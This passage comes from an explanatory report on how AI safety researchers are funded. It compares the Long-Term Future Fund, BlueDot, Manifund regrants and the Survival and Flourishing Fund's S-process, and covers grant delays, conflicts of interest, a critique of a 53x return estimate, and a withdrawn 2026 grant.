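Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame for the delays. Managers generally worked only 3 to 10 hours a week for the fund, alongside other jobs, and struggled to keep track of many separate deadlines. Rolling applications had made this worse, though she thought they had brought in good projects that other funders would have missed. She changed the form to warn people with urgent deadlines that they might not hear back in time and should also apply elsewhere.

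Some researchers used one grant to cover a shortage left by another. Adam Shimi ran short while doing independent AI safety research on an earlier grant from the fund, and received a further $17,355. Thomas Moynihan received $27,819 for six months' work on a book while he waited for money from a different funder. Such grants prevent a gap in income, but the researcher has to apply again for each one.

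Having to reapply can also influence what people study. When Habryka explained the decision to grant $80,000 to Alex Flint, another independent researcher, he warned that people are tempted to work on easier problems because they bring progress and prestige sooner, even if the results are less useful. A researcher who has to impress a funder again in four months has another reason to choose an easier problem.

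The fund's 2023 explanation for donors included fictional applications based on real ones. In one, a computer scientist had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety, without substantial results, and wanted $85,000 to move into a more theoretical field. The fund expected to pay for this only if it raised about $7.5 million in six months, well above its $5 million target. This showed researchers that a disappointing first grant could count against them, although Collman's case suggests that managers made exceptions for ambitious work.

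It is harder to tell how much applicants adjusted their stated views to match the managers'. Bergal worried that paying for undergraduate degrees would attract people who only pretended to care about the fund's causes. The managers' tastes clearly mattered, since a student whose project had excited a prominent researcher could still be a borderline case if the fund's managers and advisers weren't excited by it. The fund told applicants not to tailor proposals to its published examples, but it could do little to stop them.

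However, Habryka recommended $220,000 in 2023 for a year's work by Alexander Turner, whose research direction he strongly disagreed with. Turner had produced more insight than Habryka expected, and Habryka particularly wanted to reward work that showed he had been at least partly wrong. Turner had a record of several years of research, some of it paid for by the same fund, which a newcomer who disagrees with a manager would lack.

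Funders' priorities can also change during a project. The fund raised its standard for grants in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, because other funders and employers had become interested in the field. A researcher partway through such a project would have faced a stricter review at renewal, even if the work was going well.

### A counterweight to the AI companies

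One of the fund's main arguments for supporting independent researchers was that AI companies' own teams do a large share of technical AI safety research. People who hope to work at a company may hesitate to criticise it, while researchers with other income can more easily challenge the companies' assumptions or accuse one of acting irresponsibly. The fund argued that most other large funders had real or apparent conflicts of interest, for example because their donors had big investments in AI companies. It claimed only that one funder with this aim was better than none, not that its grants came close to balancing the companies' influence.

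The argument is weaker if grantees go on to join the companies. Zhang believed that Anthropic had hired some of the independent researchers the fund paid to work on sparse autoencoders. A grantee who hopes for such a job has the same reason for caution as anyone else who wants one.

The fund also relied on one large donor. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied about 45% of its money in 2022, and Bergal worked there while she chaired the fund. In 2023 the two organizations agreed to become more independent of each other. For a time, Open Philanthropy gave two dollars for every dollar from small donors, up to $3.5 million. This let small donors determine how much the fund received, but Open Philanthropy still supplied two-thirds of the money raised this way. The fund expected to depend more on individual donations afterwards and therefore to change its standard more often, which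 made it a less predictable source of income for researchers.

Critics worried more about the managers' social circle. In its April 2019 report, the Long-Term Future Fund said a manager had recommended one researcher partly because the manager learned a lot about AI safety whenever they talked. Researchers at MIRI were to assess the quality of the work, which provided some outside checking. But a stranger with the same ideas wouldn't have had those conversations. In another early round, a manager acknowledged that the grants probably favoured people the team already knew, because he didn't have time to assess strangers. A reader replied that managers without that time shouldn't have the job.

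A former manager made a similar complaint in 2023. They had left the fund because of other duties, and chose not to return because they had become sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. They wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if those people had less expertise. Bergal also favoured more managers or a full-time chair, but said the fund had struggled to recruit because suitable people preferred to focus on their own work. Zhang later joined full-time, to work mainly on the LTFF.

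### Why the fund closed

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), its outgoing lead wrote that the fund was closing because newer funders were making many of the grants that had once been rare, and because the managers had other work they considered more valuable. A shortage of money doesn't explain the closure, since the fund still had about $3.7 million in August 2026, roughly three times what Manifund recorded for the whole of 2025.

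The Centre for Effective Altruism could comfortably handle most of the fund's grants. But many of the lead's favourites went to individuals, profit-making companies or work close to policy, and some created legal or reputational risks for the Centre. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and the lead had begun to consider only those the Centre could readily manage. The lead thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working within it. The successor fund belongs to the same charity and also pays individuals, so it may have the same difficulties. The Centre is trying to simplify the process.

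The lead also defended using part-time managers, arguing that people who spend most of their time on research or running organisations stay in closer contact with the field than full-time grantmakers and are better at noticing important ideas that others have overlooked. The former manager who wanted more full-time staff was concerned with reliability and fairness, and the fund's late replies support that concern. There is less evidence on whether its part-time experts chose better research, because the fund published little about results.

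The managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects. Most of it went into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a platform Habryka had started where several funders could give together. The remaining $0.9 million or so was a starting grant for the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Applications moved to Lightcone Commons only if the applicants had agreed to share them, and those applicants didn't need to apply again.

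Because Habryka helped to run both the old fund and the new platform, Lightcone waived its 5% fees on the LTFF's contribution of about $2 million, a saving of around $100,000. A reader welcomed this but thought it a bigger issue that, in such a small field, many recipients would probably be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The reader thought such conflicts were unavoidable, and acceptable as long as everyone acknowledged them.

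### Where applicants can go now

The Transformative AI Fund has kept the open application form. It makes grants, usually of less than $150,000, to individuals, new organisations and existing organisations with new projects. Lowe Lundin runs it full-time. EA Funds believes the field has too few organisations that can hire people and use large donations. A lone researcher can still apply, but one who hopes to found an organisation fits the fund's purpose better.

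By 1 November 2026 the Transformative AI Fund had not published any of its grants. It promised a report before the end of the year, and then one every quarter. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, had relied on the LTFF's judgement for its own fund but decided it couldn't transfer that trust to a new team. In *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), it said it planned to evaluate the Transformative AI Fund in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine.

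BlueDot Impact already has a longer record, which began with very small grants. Its *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* describes 77 of them, mostly to people on its courses and mostly for computing costs. Under the earlier terms in its *Rapid grants for BlueDot projects*, researchers typically couldn't claim pay for their own time. They now can, and they no longer need to have taken a course.

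By 1 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, more grants than the LTFF made in nine years. BlueDot's grants averaged about $7,200, compared with roughly $42,000 at the LTFF. Later that month, BlueDot Impact's *Grants* page showed 1,473 grants totalling about $11.9 million, including grants from newer programmes for media work and for starting projects.

| Programme | Size of grant | Time to a decision | Checking |
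|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, 2022–23 | $34,600 on average | 29 days (median) | Managers reviewed results at renewal |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually under $150,000 | 6–8 weeks, currently longer | The fund plans quarterly public reports |
| BlueDot rapid grants | Up to $20,000 | 5 days on average | Short form; any required checks before payment |
| BlueDot career transition grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | About 2 weeks | Weekly updates, regular meetings and a final report |

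The rapid grants suit someone who needs a few thousand dollars soon. BlueDot Impact estimates that the form takes 15 minutes, and it pays the grant in a single sum. A researcher who needs to cover rent for most of a year would apply for a career transition grant instead.

These grants come with much closer supervision. According to BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants*, applicants provide evidence of recent work, a budget and a list of milestones, and some have an interview. Recipients must work on the project full-time and send weekly updates. If they find a full-time job before the grant ends, they return the remaining money. BlueDot can't send money to some countries, including India and China, and generally doesn't pay for a master's degree or doctorate, both of which the LTFF sometimes funded.

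Weekly updates could help someone learning a new field, because an adviser can spot a failing plan early, but they suit a theorist less well. Collman's manager was willing to wait for results on a hard problem, while a BlueDot grantee has to report each week on what they have produced and learned. BlueDot does expect plans to change, and it counts useful evidence as progress even when the original approach fails.

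BlueDot is also more dependent on Coefficient, the field's largest funder, than the LTFF was trying to be. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, to be spent over three years, and made another grant when BlueDot took over Coefficient's career transition programme.

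## Giving one person a budget: Manifund's regrants

Manifund lets donors give a budget to a regrantor, someone whose judgement they trust, so a researcher needs to convince only one person instead of a committee. It has run a regranting programme for AI safety every year since 2023, after the FTX Future Fund tried the method on a much larger scale. Most regrantors have other jobs in the field, and many of their grants begin with a conversation rather than an application form.

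### How a regrant works

Manifund described the process when it launched the programme:

1. A donor gives money to Manifund's registered charity and divides it among regrantors.
2. A regrantor finds a project, or picks one that someone has posted on Manifund's site, and publishes the amount and the reasons for the grant.
3. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission.
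4. Manifund credits the money to the recipient's account on the site, and the recipient withdraws it.

The staff don't try to judge whether another project deserves the money more. They leave that to the regrantor.

The first 14 regrantors, all volunteers, had between $50,000 and $400,000 each. By 2025 a budget was at least $100,000, meant mostly for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, according to Manifund (2025). When a grant is urgent, the money can reach the recipient's bank less than a week after the regrantor recommends it, whereas applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022–23 typically waited 29 days for an answer. The money is also less likely to fall through than with many promises of funding, because Manifund usually holds it before the regrantor offers it. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its own costs, or $5,000 on a budget of $100,000.

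In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million, according to Manifund (2026). The grant list in Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that this total covers 146 grants made from April 2025 to June 2026, an average of about $13,700 each. Some grants paid for one person's time, such as $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. But four organisations, Forethought, Lyptus Research, Lightcone and Apart, received a combined $765,000, or 38% of the total. Manifund had advised regrantors that organisations that had raised over $1 million should already be known to larger funders. Forethought received the most, $365,000, and had sought $3.9 million in its own campaign.

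### Six months for Joseph Bloom

In July 2023 a regrantor, Marcus Abramovitch, gave $25,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had already spent six months doing interpretability research on his own. Manifund says the grant paid for six more months. Bloom's Manifund account also shows a second payment of $25,000 and $1,400 in smaller gifts, so Abramovitch provided just under half of the $51,400 total.

Bloom planned to study small models trained on recorded behaviour in a simple grid world, hoping to learn how AI systems represent goals. In a progress report, he wrote that the work had gone more slowly than he expected. He and a colleague had found and changed one of these internal representations, and he had then worked with someone else on how a language model stores the spelling of words. He didn't feel he could claim much progress for the field. Language models had turned out to be easier to interpret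 than he had assumed, which made his simpler models less useful.

He asked his two main funders if he could switch to sparse autoencoders, which Logan Smith's team had also used, and they agreed. He then built software for training them and published a set for GPT-2 Small, an older language model. This software became SAE Lens, which many interpretability researchers now use. Bloom later worked with Google DeepMind on a related project and now leads research on model transparency at the UK AI Security Institute.

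So the most valuable result came from work the original proposal hadn't described. A funder who held Bloom to his plan would have got more research on grid worlds. But Abramovitch shares the credit for the switch with others. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at DeepMind, was supervising Bloom through MATS, a research training programme, and another funder had given Bloom a further six months of funding. Nanda thought Bloom would learn more inside an organisation than alone, but DeepMind had recently interviewed Bloom and turned him down, so a job there wasn't the alternative to the grant.

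He also worried about computing costs. Training a dozen sparse autoencoders on a small model cost about $400, and he thought he might need two to five times his budget of $10,000 a year. He wanted access to a computing cluster rather than more cash, because he didn't want the stress of managing a large sum.

### Five weeks for Rob Long

Joel Becker, another regrantor, gave $7,200 in October 2023 to Robert Long, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. Long's proposal, *Empirical research into AI consciousness and moral patienthood*, asked for five weeks' pay to write a research strategy and do more experimental work.

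Becker had heard Long consider asking an AI company for a desk and access to its models, then decide against it. Becker thought it absurd that one of the leading experts on the subject would hesitate over such a small request. Long was spending a little under half his time on media requests, job applications and requests for funding. Becker estimated this at 20 hours a week, or 100 hours over five weeks, and raised it to 120 to cover expenses and a possible underestimate. At $60 an hour, that came to $7,200. Other donors added $4,820, taking the project just past its $12,000 goal.

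Becker published his doubts along with his reasons. He wrote that he didn't think Long needed the money "in some sense", and that he was far outside his own expertise, so he was relying on Long to make sensible decisions. He also disclosed that he had learned of the opportunity through sharing a house with Long for a couple of months earlier that year.

Long finished a paper with Ethan Perez, a researcher at Anthropic, on whether an AI system's statements about itself could be evidence of its moral status. Other research has since built on the paper. In his final report, which he submitted late, Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". A year after the grant, he founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out an outside welfare evaluation of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.

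Long was already writing the paper with Perez when Becker made the grant, so the money probably led to the paper being finished sooner rather than making it possible. It is harder to connect five weeks of pay to Eleos, which was founded a year later. Still, $7,200 is a low price for 120 hours of an expert's time, and the grant would have been reasonable even if Eleos had never existed.

### The first money for Timaeus

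The third grant went to Jesse Hoogland and three colleagues, who wanted to spend six months testing developmental interpretability, a proposal to understand neural networks by studying how their internal structure forms during training. They were especially interested in phase transitions, when a network changes abruptly. Four regrantors gave them $143,200, according to Manifund's review of its own grants, *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025). Most of the money came from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had mentored Hoogland through MATS.

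Hoogland had posted the proposal through Manifund's open call. Manifund's *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)* (2023) describes how Rachel Weinberg, another regrantor, offered to add 10% to whatever others gave, and how Hubinger took up the offer. The team launched Timaeus as an organisation in October 2023 and received $455,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) that autumn. Hoogland later reported that experiments in several settings had confirmed the main predictions, although the team had not finished one of the planned analyses.

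Timaeus then returned to Manifund, asking for $670,000 for four more projects, and received $80,680. In a closing report more than a year after the funded work had stopped, Hoogland (2026) wrote that the team had not tried to complete all four, partly because it was short of money and partly because its research priorities had changed. It had published papers related to two of the projects, but had not built its proposed detector for hidden behaviour in models and had dropped a study of a method for getting around models' safety training. Nobody seems to have asked for the money back.

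By then Timaeus had received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and merged into Resolution, the organisation to which Coefficient gave $160 million.

### Did the stake grow 53 times?

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the first donors to Timaeus would have earned if it had been a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from the UK AI Security Institute, but one of the institute's researchers may deserve much of the credit, so Manifund attributed only 20% of the $160 million to Timaeus. That is $32 million, about 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. On this basis, the regrantors' $143,000 "would have grown 53x" to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had regranted in total.

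The calculation assumes that the donors in each year buy the same fraction of the credit for Timaeus's work, so that its price rose 53-fold, from $599,700 in 2023 to $32 million in 2026. But no one bought or sold such a share. Grants fund a team's spending, and their size depends on how many people the team wants to hire, how many years the money has to last and how much the funder has. Coefficient expected to give more than twice as much to reduce catastrophic risks in 2026 as in 2025. A funder with more money can make larger grants even if the research hasn't improved.

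The comparison with a startup also leaves out dilution. A startup normally creates new shares each time it raises money, so the first investors own a smaller part of the company. Suppose each year's donors from 2024 to 2026 received new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged total. The 2023 donors would keep 80% of 80% of 80% of their original stake, or 51%, and their return would fall from 53 times to 27. Manifund's figure holds only if the founders sold part of their own share each time instead of creating new shares.

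Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's calculation | 53 | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets credit for 50% of Resolution | 133 | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets credit for 10% of Resolution | 27 | $3.8M |
| Each later year's donors dilute earlier ones by 20% | 27 | $3.9M |
| Valued by Coefficient's 2025 grants, before the merger | 6 | $0.8M |

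The claim that this one grant repaid the whole programme is wrong if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit for Resolution. Nobody can estimate that share precisely enough to rule out a figure that low.

The last row relates to a different problem: Manifund chose its example after seeing the result. It did compare the winning grant with everything it had regranted, including the failures, which is a fair way to judge a strategy that relies on a few successes for most of its value. But at the end of 2025 the same method would have valued the stake at about $830,000, less than a fifth of the total regranted. A single merger then changed the assessment of three years of grants from unfavorable to favorable. A donor deciding whether to fund the next group of regrantors can't assume that they will make another grant as successful as the one to Timaeus, which Manifund itself thinks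 may be the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure.

Donors also have to ask what would have happened without them, whereas an investor makes the same profit whether or not someone else would have bought the shares. The team had already applied to the SFF and another funder, Lightspeed, when it posted its proposal on Manifund. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and credited the regrants with starting it several months sooner. Hoogland was "pretty sure" that public support from the regrantors helped persuade the SFF. If the regrants raised the chance of Timaeus existing by 10 percentage points, about $760,000 of the $7.6 million would be attributable to them. That is five times what they cost, but far less than $5.2 million.

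Even a correct figure would measure money raised, and the $160 million is what Resolution's research will cost. Coefficient's decision to pay it is evidence that well-informed people expect the research to be worth more, but they could be wrong, and the money could have done good elsewhere. A better argument for the regrant is that it gave a capable team a head start of several months for $143,000, which Manifund argues could matter a great deal if AI progress is fast. It may well have been an excellent grant for that reason, even if it didn't justify the other $5 million.

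### Funding people you know

Hubinger knew Hoogland's abilities from mentoring him, and Becker learned of Long's hesitation by living with him. A committee reading applications would have had neither source of information. Manifund asks regrantors to look within their own networks for "local" grants that larger funders haven't seen. These connections also make it hard to tell whether a regrantor has found an undervalued researcher or is helping a friend, and an equally good researcher whom no regrantor knows may never be considered.

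Some conflicts of interest are more direct. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 from his budget to a publication that his own organisation was starting and that he now edits. Richardson thought the publication was promising but the grant was a poor use of regranting, since a donor who admires Hendrycks's organisation can give to it directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication had been running for only a couple of weeks. He suggested judging a similar grant instead, $190,000 towards a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, which became a standard test for methods of making models forget such knowledge. Donors to a regrantor are paying for an outside opinion, and a conflict of interest removes it, even if the project is good.

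Manifund faced a similar complaint at the start. Weinberg, who worked there, had a budget of $50,000 and was married to Austin Chen, who ran the launch. One reader found no record of her making grants and thought the choice looked like favouritism. Chen replied that he and Weinberg had budgets mainly to test the site as users, and invited people to judge her grants. Others thought $5,000 or $10,000 would have been enough for a test. Weinberg was later among the first to back Timaeus, which supports her judgement but doesn't resolve the objection to how she got the budget.

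Manifund guards against conflicts of interest mainly by making them public. On its grant form, it asks regrantors to disclose romantic, professional, financial, housemate and family ties to the recipient. In one case Kidd, a regrantor who helps to run MATS, listed his affiliations and funded only part of a project, to reduce his conflict of interest and leave room for other donors. Richardson suggested being more sceptical when regrantors fund projects they are involved in, but not banning such grants. Readers can see the disclosures and object, although usually only after the regrantor has decided.

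Publicity has a downside for recipients. One commenter at the launch pointed out that anyone searching for a grantee with an unusual name would find the grant, while a John Smith would be harder to find. Manifund recommended that people with sensitive requests apply elsewhere. That probably excludes many people, since more than a quarter of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees in 2023–24 wanted anonymity or no public report.

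Giving the decision to one person doesn't guarantee speed either, because regrantors with separate budgets can each wait for another to pay. Chen remembered this happening with Timaeus, which everyone thought was obviously good. One reader of Manifund's calculation proposed that if a small funder gives $50,000 and a larger one later gives $500,000, the larger funder should repay the first $50,000. This would reward the small funder for moving early on a project that others were likely to support. The SFF's Speculation Grants work in a similar way.

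Regrantors may also have little time. Manifund would like them to spend at least five hours a month on regranting. A critic complained in *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive, and that applicants weren't told their proposals might never be evaluated by anyone with a budget. Even an active regrantor may hear of few new opportunities. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, a regrantor with $50,000 found that contacts rarely thought of any, and that the budget was too small for suggestions such as funding someone to start an organisation.

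### Budgets from AI company employees

Manifund hoped to raise at least $2 million for 2026, and preferably $5 million. The lower amount would be enough to give 10 to 15 regrantors $100,000 each. Manifund also invited people who had at least $50,000 to donate to become regrantors of their own money. It particularly wanted employees of AI companies, who had made some of its best grants with other people's donations and could now more easily spend their own wealth.

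Manifund helps these donors make payments that are awkward to make alone. Many of the grants it likes best go to people without a charity, including independent researchers, and a donor-advised fund can't readily pay such people. Manifund acts as fiscal sponsor, gets the grant agreement signed and transfers the money. This could give researchers a large new source of income that no committee controls.

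An employee who spends their own money on a friend isn't misusing another donor's trust. But the employee can get a tax deduction only if Manifund is willing to refuse grants the employee wants to make.

More money from employees of AI companies could also make it harder for researchers to criticise those companies, although the Long-Term Future Fund had hoped to make such criticism easier. A researcher who depends on money from an Anthropic employee may worry about offending them, even if the employee would welcome the criticism. Readers can at least check public grant records to see who funds the research.

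The pool of regrantors is likely to stay close to Manifund's existing network. Manifund (2026) listed people it would like to recruit, including the past grantees Bloom, Long and Hoogland and several employees of Anthropic and DeepMind. Past grantees have direct experience of what early money can do, and a record that donors can examine, but they tend to know the people Manifund already knows. Manifund admitted it could use more names in the list's category for people with connections in other fields and countries, which contains one person, a college student working at an AI safety organisation.

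### An open call with familiar reviewers

Grantmaking.ai's open round in mid-2026 gave strangers a more definite chance, since it funded 33 of 581 applications, or about one in 18. Its $1 million comes to about $1,700 per application submitted, which is good pay for an afternoon spent on a proposal but poor pay for two weeks. Its average grant was more than twice the average regrant in Manifund's 2025 cycle.

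Applicants to such a round don't need to have met a regrantor, but their written proposals compete with hundreds of others. The reviewers may still be regrantors. *Find funding fast*, which appears to describe the same initiative, lists three Manifund regrantors, Kidd, Abramovitch and Gavin Leech, as the first reviewers. Timaeus also came to Manifund through an open call, but Hoogland's former mentor was one of the people with money to give, so its success is weak evidence of how a stranger would have fared.

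## A recommended grant withdrawn: the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks about a dozen people to value applications, combines their answers with software and leaves the final decision to its donors, whereas a regrantor can approve a grant alone. Most of SFF's money has come from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer at Skype. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes him as one of the largest shareholders in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the main 2026 round.

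On 3 October 2026, three days after announcing the round's results, SFF publicly withdrew its recommendation of a grant to the researcher John Wentworth. The Long-Term Future Fund had once passed his open-ended work to a private donor.

### How the S-process sets a grant

SFF calls its method the S-process, where the S stands for "simulation". According to the fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Tallinn developed it with Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka. Advisers, whom the fund calls recommenders, read the applications. For each project, a recommender draws a curve showing how much good each further dollar would do. The first dollars might pay a researcher's rent and later ones a faster computer, so the curve normally slopes down. The funder draws similar curves showing how useful it would be to let each recommender direct more money. Software turns the curves into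 proposed grants, which change as people talk and revise their curves.

Suppose a funder has $100,000 and two recommenders, Ana and Ben, who are considering a year of one person's research and a series of workshops. The table shows how many points each of them gives the first dollar to each project. Both think the value of a further dollar falls by one point for every $10,000 a project receives.

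| Recommender | First dollar to the research | First dollar to the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 |

The funder first lets Ana and Ben direct $50,000 each. Ana gives $40,000 to the research, after which she values another dollar to either project at 6 points. She splits her last $10,000 evenly, so she gives $45,000 to the research and $5,000 to the workshops. Ben gives everything to the workshops because he values even his last dollar there at 3 points, and the first dollar to the research at only 2. The research receives $45,000 and the workshops $55,000.

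Now suppose the funder trusts Ana more, and lets her direct $80,000 and Ben $20,000. Ana gives $60,000 to the research and $20,000 to the workshops, and Ben again gives everything to the workshops. The researcher's grant has grown by a third, although neither recommender has changed their mind about the research.

This example assumes that Ana and Ben ignore each other's grants. If Ana knew that Ben was giving the workshops $50,000, she would value their next dollar at 1 point and spend her own $50,000 on the research. Real recommenders can read each other's notes and adjust their curves.

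Ben's low opinion doesn't stop the research from being funded, whereas a low score at the Long-Term Future Fund reduced an application's average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) confirms that the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund. The 2025 round had a main track and two smaller ones, for work on freedom and fairness in the use of AI. Wentworth's recommended grant was $258,000: $108,000 from the Main Track, $120,000 from the Freedom Track, nothing from the Fairness Track and $30,000 from a simulated recommender that averages all the recommenders' curves.

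The curves are useful only if they reflect what the recommenders believe. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender from the 2026 round describes a colleague whose curves at first assigned no value to funding any applicant beyond $1.7 million. The colleague raised some of the limits after the recommender objected. Another participant, who thought they might be that colleague, replied that the original numbers made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of the criticism.

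Applicants also find it hard to predict their grants because the funders don't settle the total budget, or each recommender's share of it, until the end. A researcher like Ana's favourite couldn't know whether to plan for $45,000 or $60,000, even after seeing both recommenders' curves.

### Faster money through Speculation Grants

Speculation Grants provide money before a round finishes. About 40 people, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls Speculators, have budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, according to Manifund. Together they have about $20 million, up from $4 million when the programme began. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the Speculators. SFF says most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months.

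A Speculation Grant also guarantees that the recommenders will consider the application in the next round. Recommenders can add an application without one, but rarely do, so most such applications are never evaluated. SFF reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a Speculation Grant. That figure leaves out most requests that no Speculator approved, so it isn't the success rate for requests.

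If the final recommendation in the round is larger than the Speculation Grant, the applicant receives the difference. If it is smaller, the applicant keeps the Speculation Grant and receives nothing further. In 2025, David Lorell had a Speculation Grant of $130,000 and a final recommendation of $230,000, leaving $100,000 still to be paid. James Payor had a Speculation Grant of $210,000 and a final recommendation of $202,000, so the amount remained $210,000. The round then replenishes the Speculators' budgets.

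Lorell, Payor and Wentworth were unusual because most of SFF's 88 recommendations that year went to organisations. SFF cannot recommend money to an individual without a fiscal sponsor, and the researcher must have an agreement with one before applying. Lightcone Infrastructure was the receiving charity for Lorell and Wentworth. By default, grantees must release their work openly, including any software.

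### The 2026 round

Applications for the main round closed on 22 April 2026, and SFF announced its recommendations on 30 September. By 15 October the fund's page showed $63.13 million for 115 grants, according to Manifund. Tallinn was to provide $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. The total was more than twice the upper end of the combined estimate for the three tracks, which was $14–28 million.

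| Source of the recommendation | Estimate | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10–20M | $13.49M |
| Freedom Track | $2–4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2–4M | $8.02M |
| Simulated average recommender | none | $10.40M |

The Freedom Track recommended nearly eight times the top of its range. Recommenders in every track could evaluate all the eligible applications, so these figures show who recommended the money rather than what it was for. The fund has often exceeded its estimates. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists $21 million against an estimate of $10 million for the first half of 2023, and $19.86 million against $5–15 million for 2024. An applicant who took the estimate as a firm limit might have been too pessimistic about applying.

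The fund had told the critical recommender to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks alone took much longer. The applications were so long that this recommender read none of them in full, and recommenders often relied on AI-generated summaries. The critical recommender still thought the fund made moderately good decisions, probably achieving more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

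Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the fund, answered some of these complaints under the post. It said it had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before, and required recommenders to form opinions on only 50. It thought a shorter form would attract more careless applications. It also said that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May, so some applicants didn't have to wait for the round. These answers account for the workload better than for the five-month wait, which matters most to a researcher whose project can't start without at least a year's funding.

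Even after recommenders have chosen a project, SFC reserves the right not to process the grant if it thinks the grant would do more harm than good. In 2026 it asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) explains that SFC first told recommenders and Speculators that this panel could approve or veto grants, when it was only supposed to advise. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake.

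Ashkie also acknowledged that the round had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions". SFC did not process some applications that recommenders wanted to fund. One recommender wrote that SFF had suggested waiting until a final policy came out in September before discussing their main concern in public.

SFC invited assessments of applicants from organisations it had previously recommended for funding or worked with. They know the field, but some may compete with the applicants. Four agreed to be named, and three of them (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) had received recommendations in 2025. SFC shares the number of positive and negative opinions with recommenders but shows individual answers only to its staff and funders. This lets the organisations speak frankly, but an applicant can't tell whether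 a rival objected.

### The withdrawal

On 3 October, SFF stated that it had learned of Wentworth's public remarks after the announcement. It found them "objectionable, disturbing, and contrary to the values of SFF", according to Manifund. Wentworth had already received a Speculation Grant, but the funders would not pay the rest of the recommended money. By mid-October he was no longer on the list of 2026 recommendations.

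Manifund gives no figure for the paid or unpaid part. The total on the fund's page fell by about $1.4 million in the first half of October, but SFF warns that details of its recommendations can change for other reasons, so the drop is not a reliable measure of how much Wentworth lost.

SFC has also said it doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Manifund doesn't connect this policy to Wentworth. The fund's statement describes the dispute from one side, and readers can't judge what he said from its adjectives.

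In 2025, Wentworth had a Speculation Grant of $200,000 and a total recommendation of $258,000. If the funders had made the same decision that year, withdrawing after they paid the Speculation Grants, he would have lost $58,000, or 22% of the total. David Lorell would have lost $100,000 of $230,000, and a researcher with no Speculation Grant would have lost the full recommended amount.

### Recommendation, commitment and payment

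A recommendation from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is advice to a funder, even when SFF publishes it with a name and an exact amount. SFF warned in 2025 that some recommendations might not become grants if Tallinn found them difficult or slow to complete. Funders can also make grants that the S-process didn't endorse. A commitment is a funder's promise to pay, perhaps in a signed agreement that sets an amount, a date and any conditions. A grant has been paid only once the money has left the funder's account.

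The 2025 announcement separated the money it recommended by how close it was to being paid:

| Status at the announcement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Already paid through Speculation Grants | $6.15M |
| Awarded as Speculation Grants but not yet paid | $0.05M |
| Recommended, with payment pending | $18.42M |
| Matching pledges, payable only if the recipient raises other money | $9.71M |

Only 18% of the $34.33 million had been paid. The matching pledges, like the fund's match for Lightcone, required recipients to find other donors by a deadline. The fund recommended $128,000 for a project called Live Theory, but $70,000 of it depended on the project raising the same amount elsewhere by the end of 2025.

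After a recommendation, a researcher can plan the work, ask when the funders will sign and tell other funders about it, but resigning from a job, turning down another grant or hiring an assistant would be risky. SFF expected to pay for the 2026 main round between the September announcement and the end of the year, so a researcher might have to wait three months for the money. Someone who spends $3,000 a month and has received $18,000 of a recommended $90,000 has six months of runway, although the full grant would cover thirty.

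A signed commitment is a better reason to give up other income, but its value depends on its terms, including whether the funder can cancel for any reason, whether payment requires the funder's approval of later reports, and what happens to work already under way. An unsigned promise may be hard to enforce, and even a binding agreement is of limited use if the funder runs out of money, as FTX's grantees found.

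A researcher is safest waiting until the funder has paid before spending any money, but one with a fiscal sponsor must then wait for the sponsor to release it. The researcher needs to know both dates, and whether the sponsor could keep paying if the funder later objected.

### Should funders be free to change their minds?

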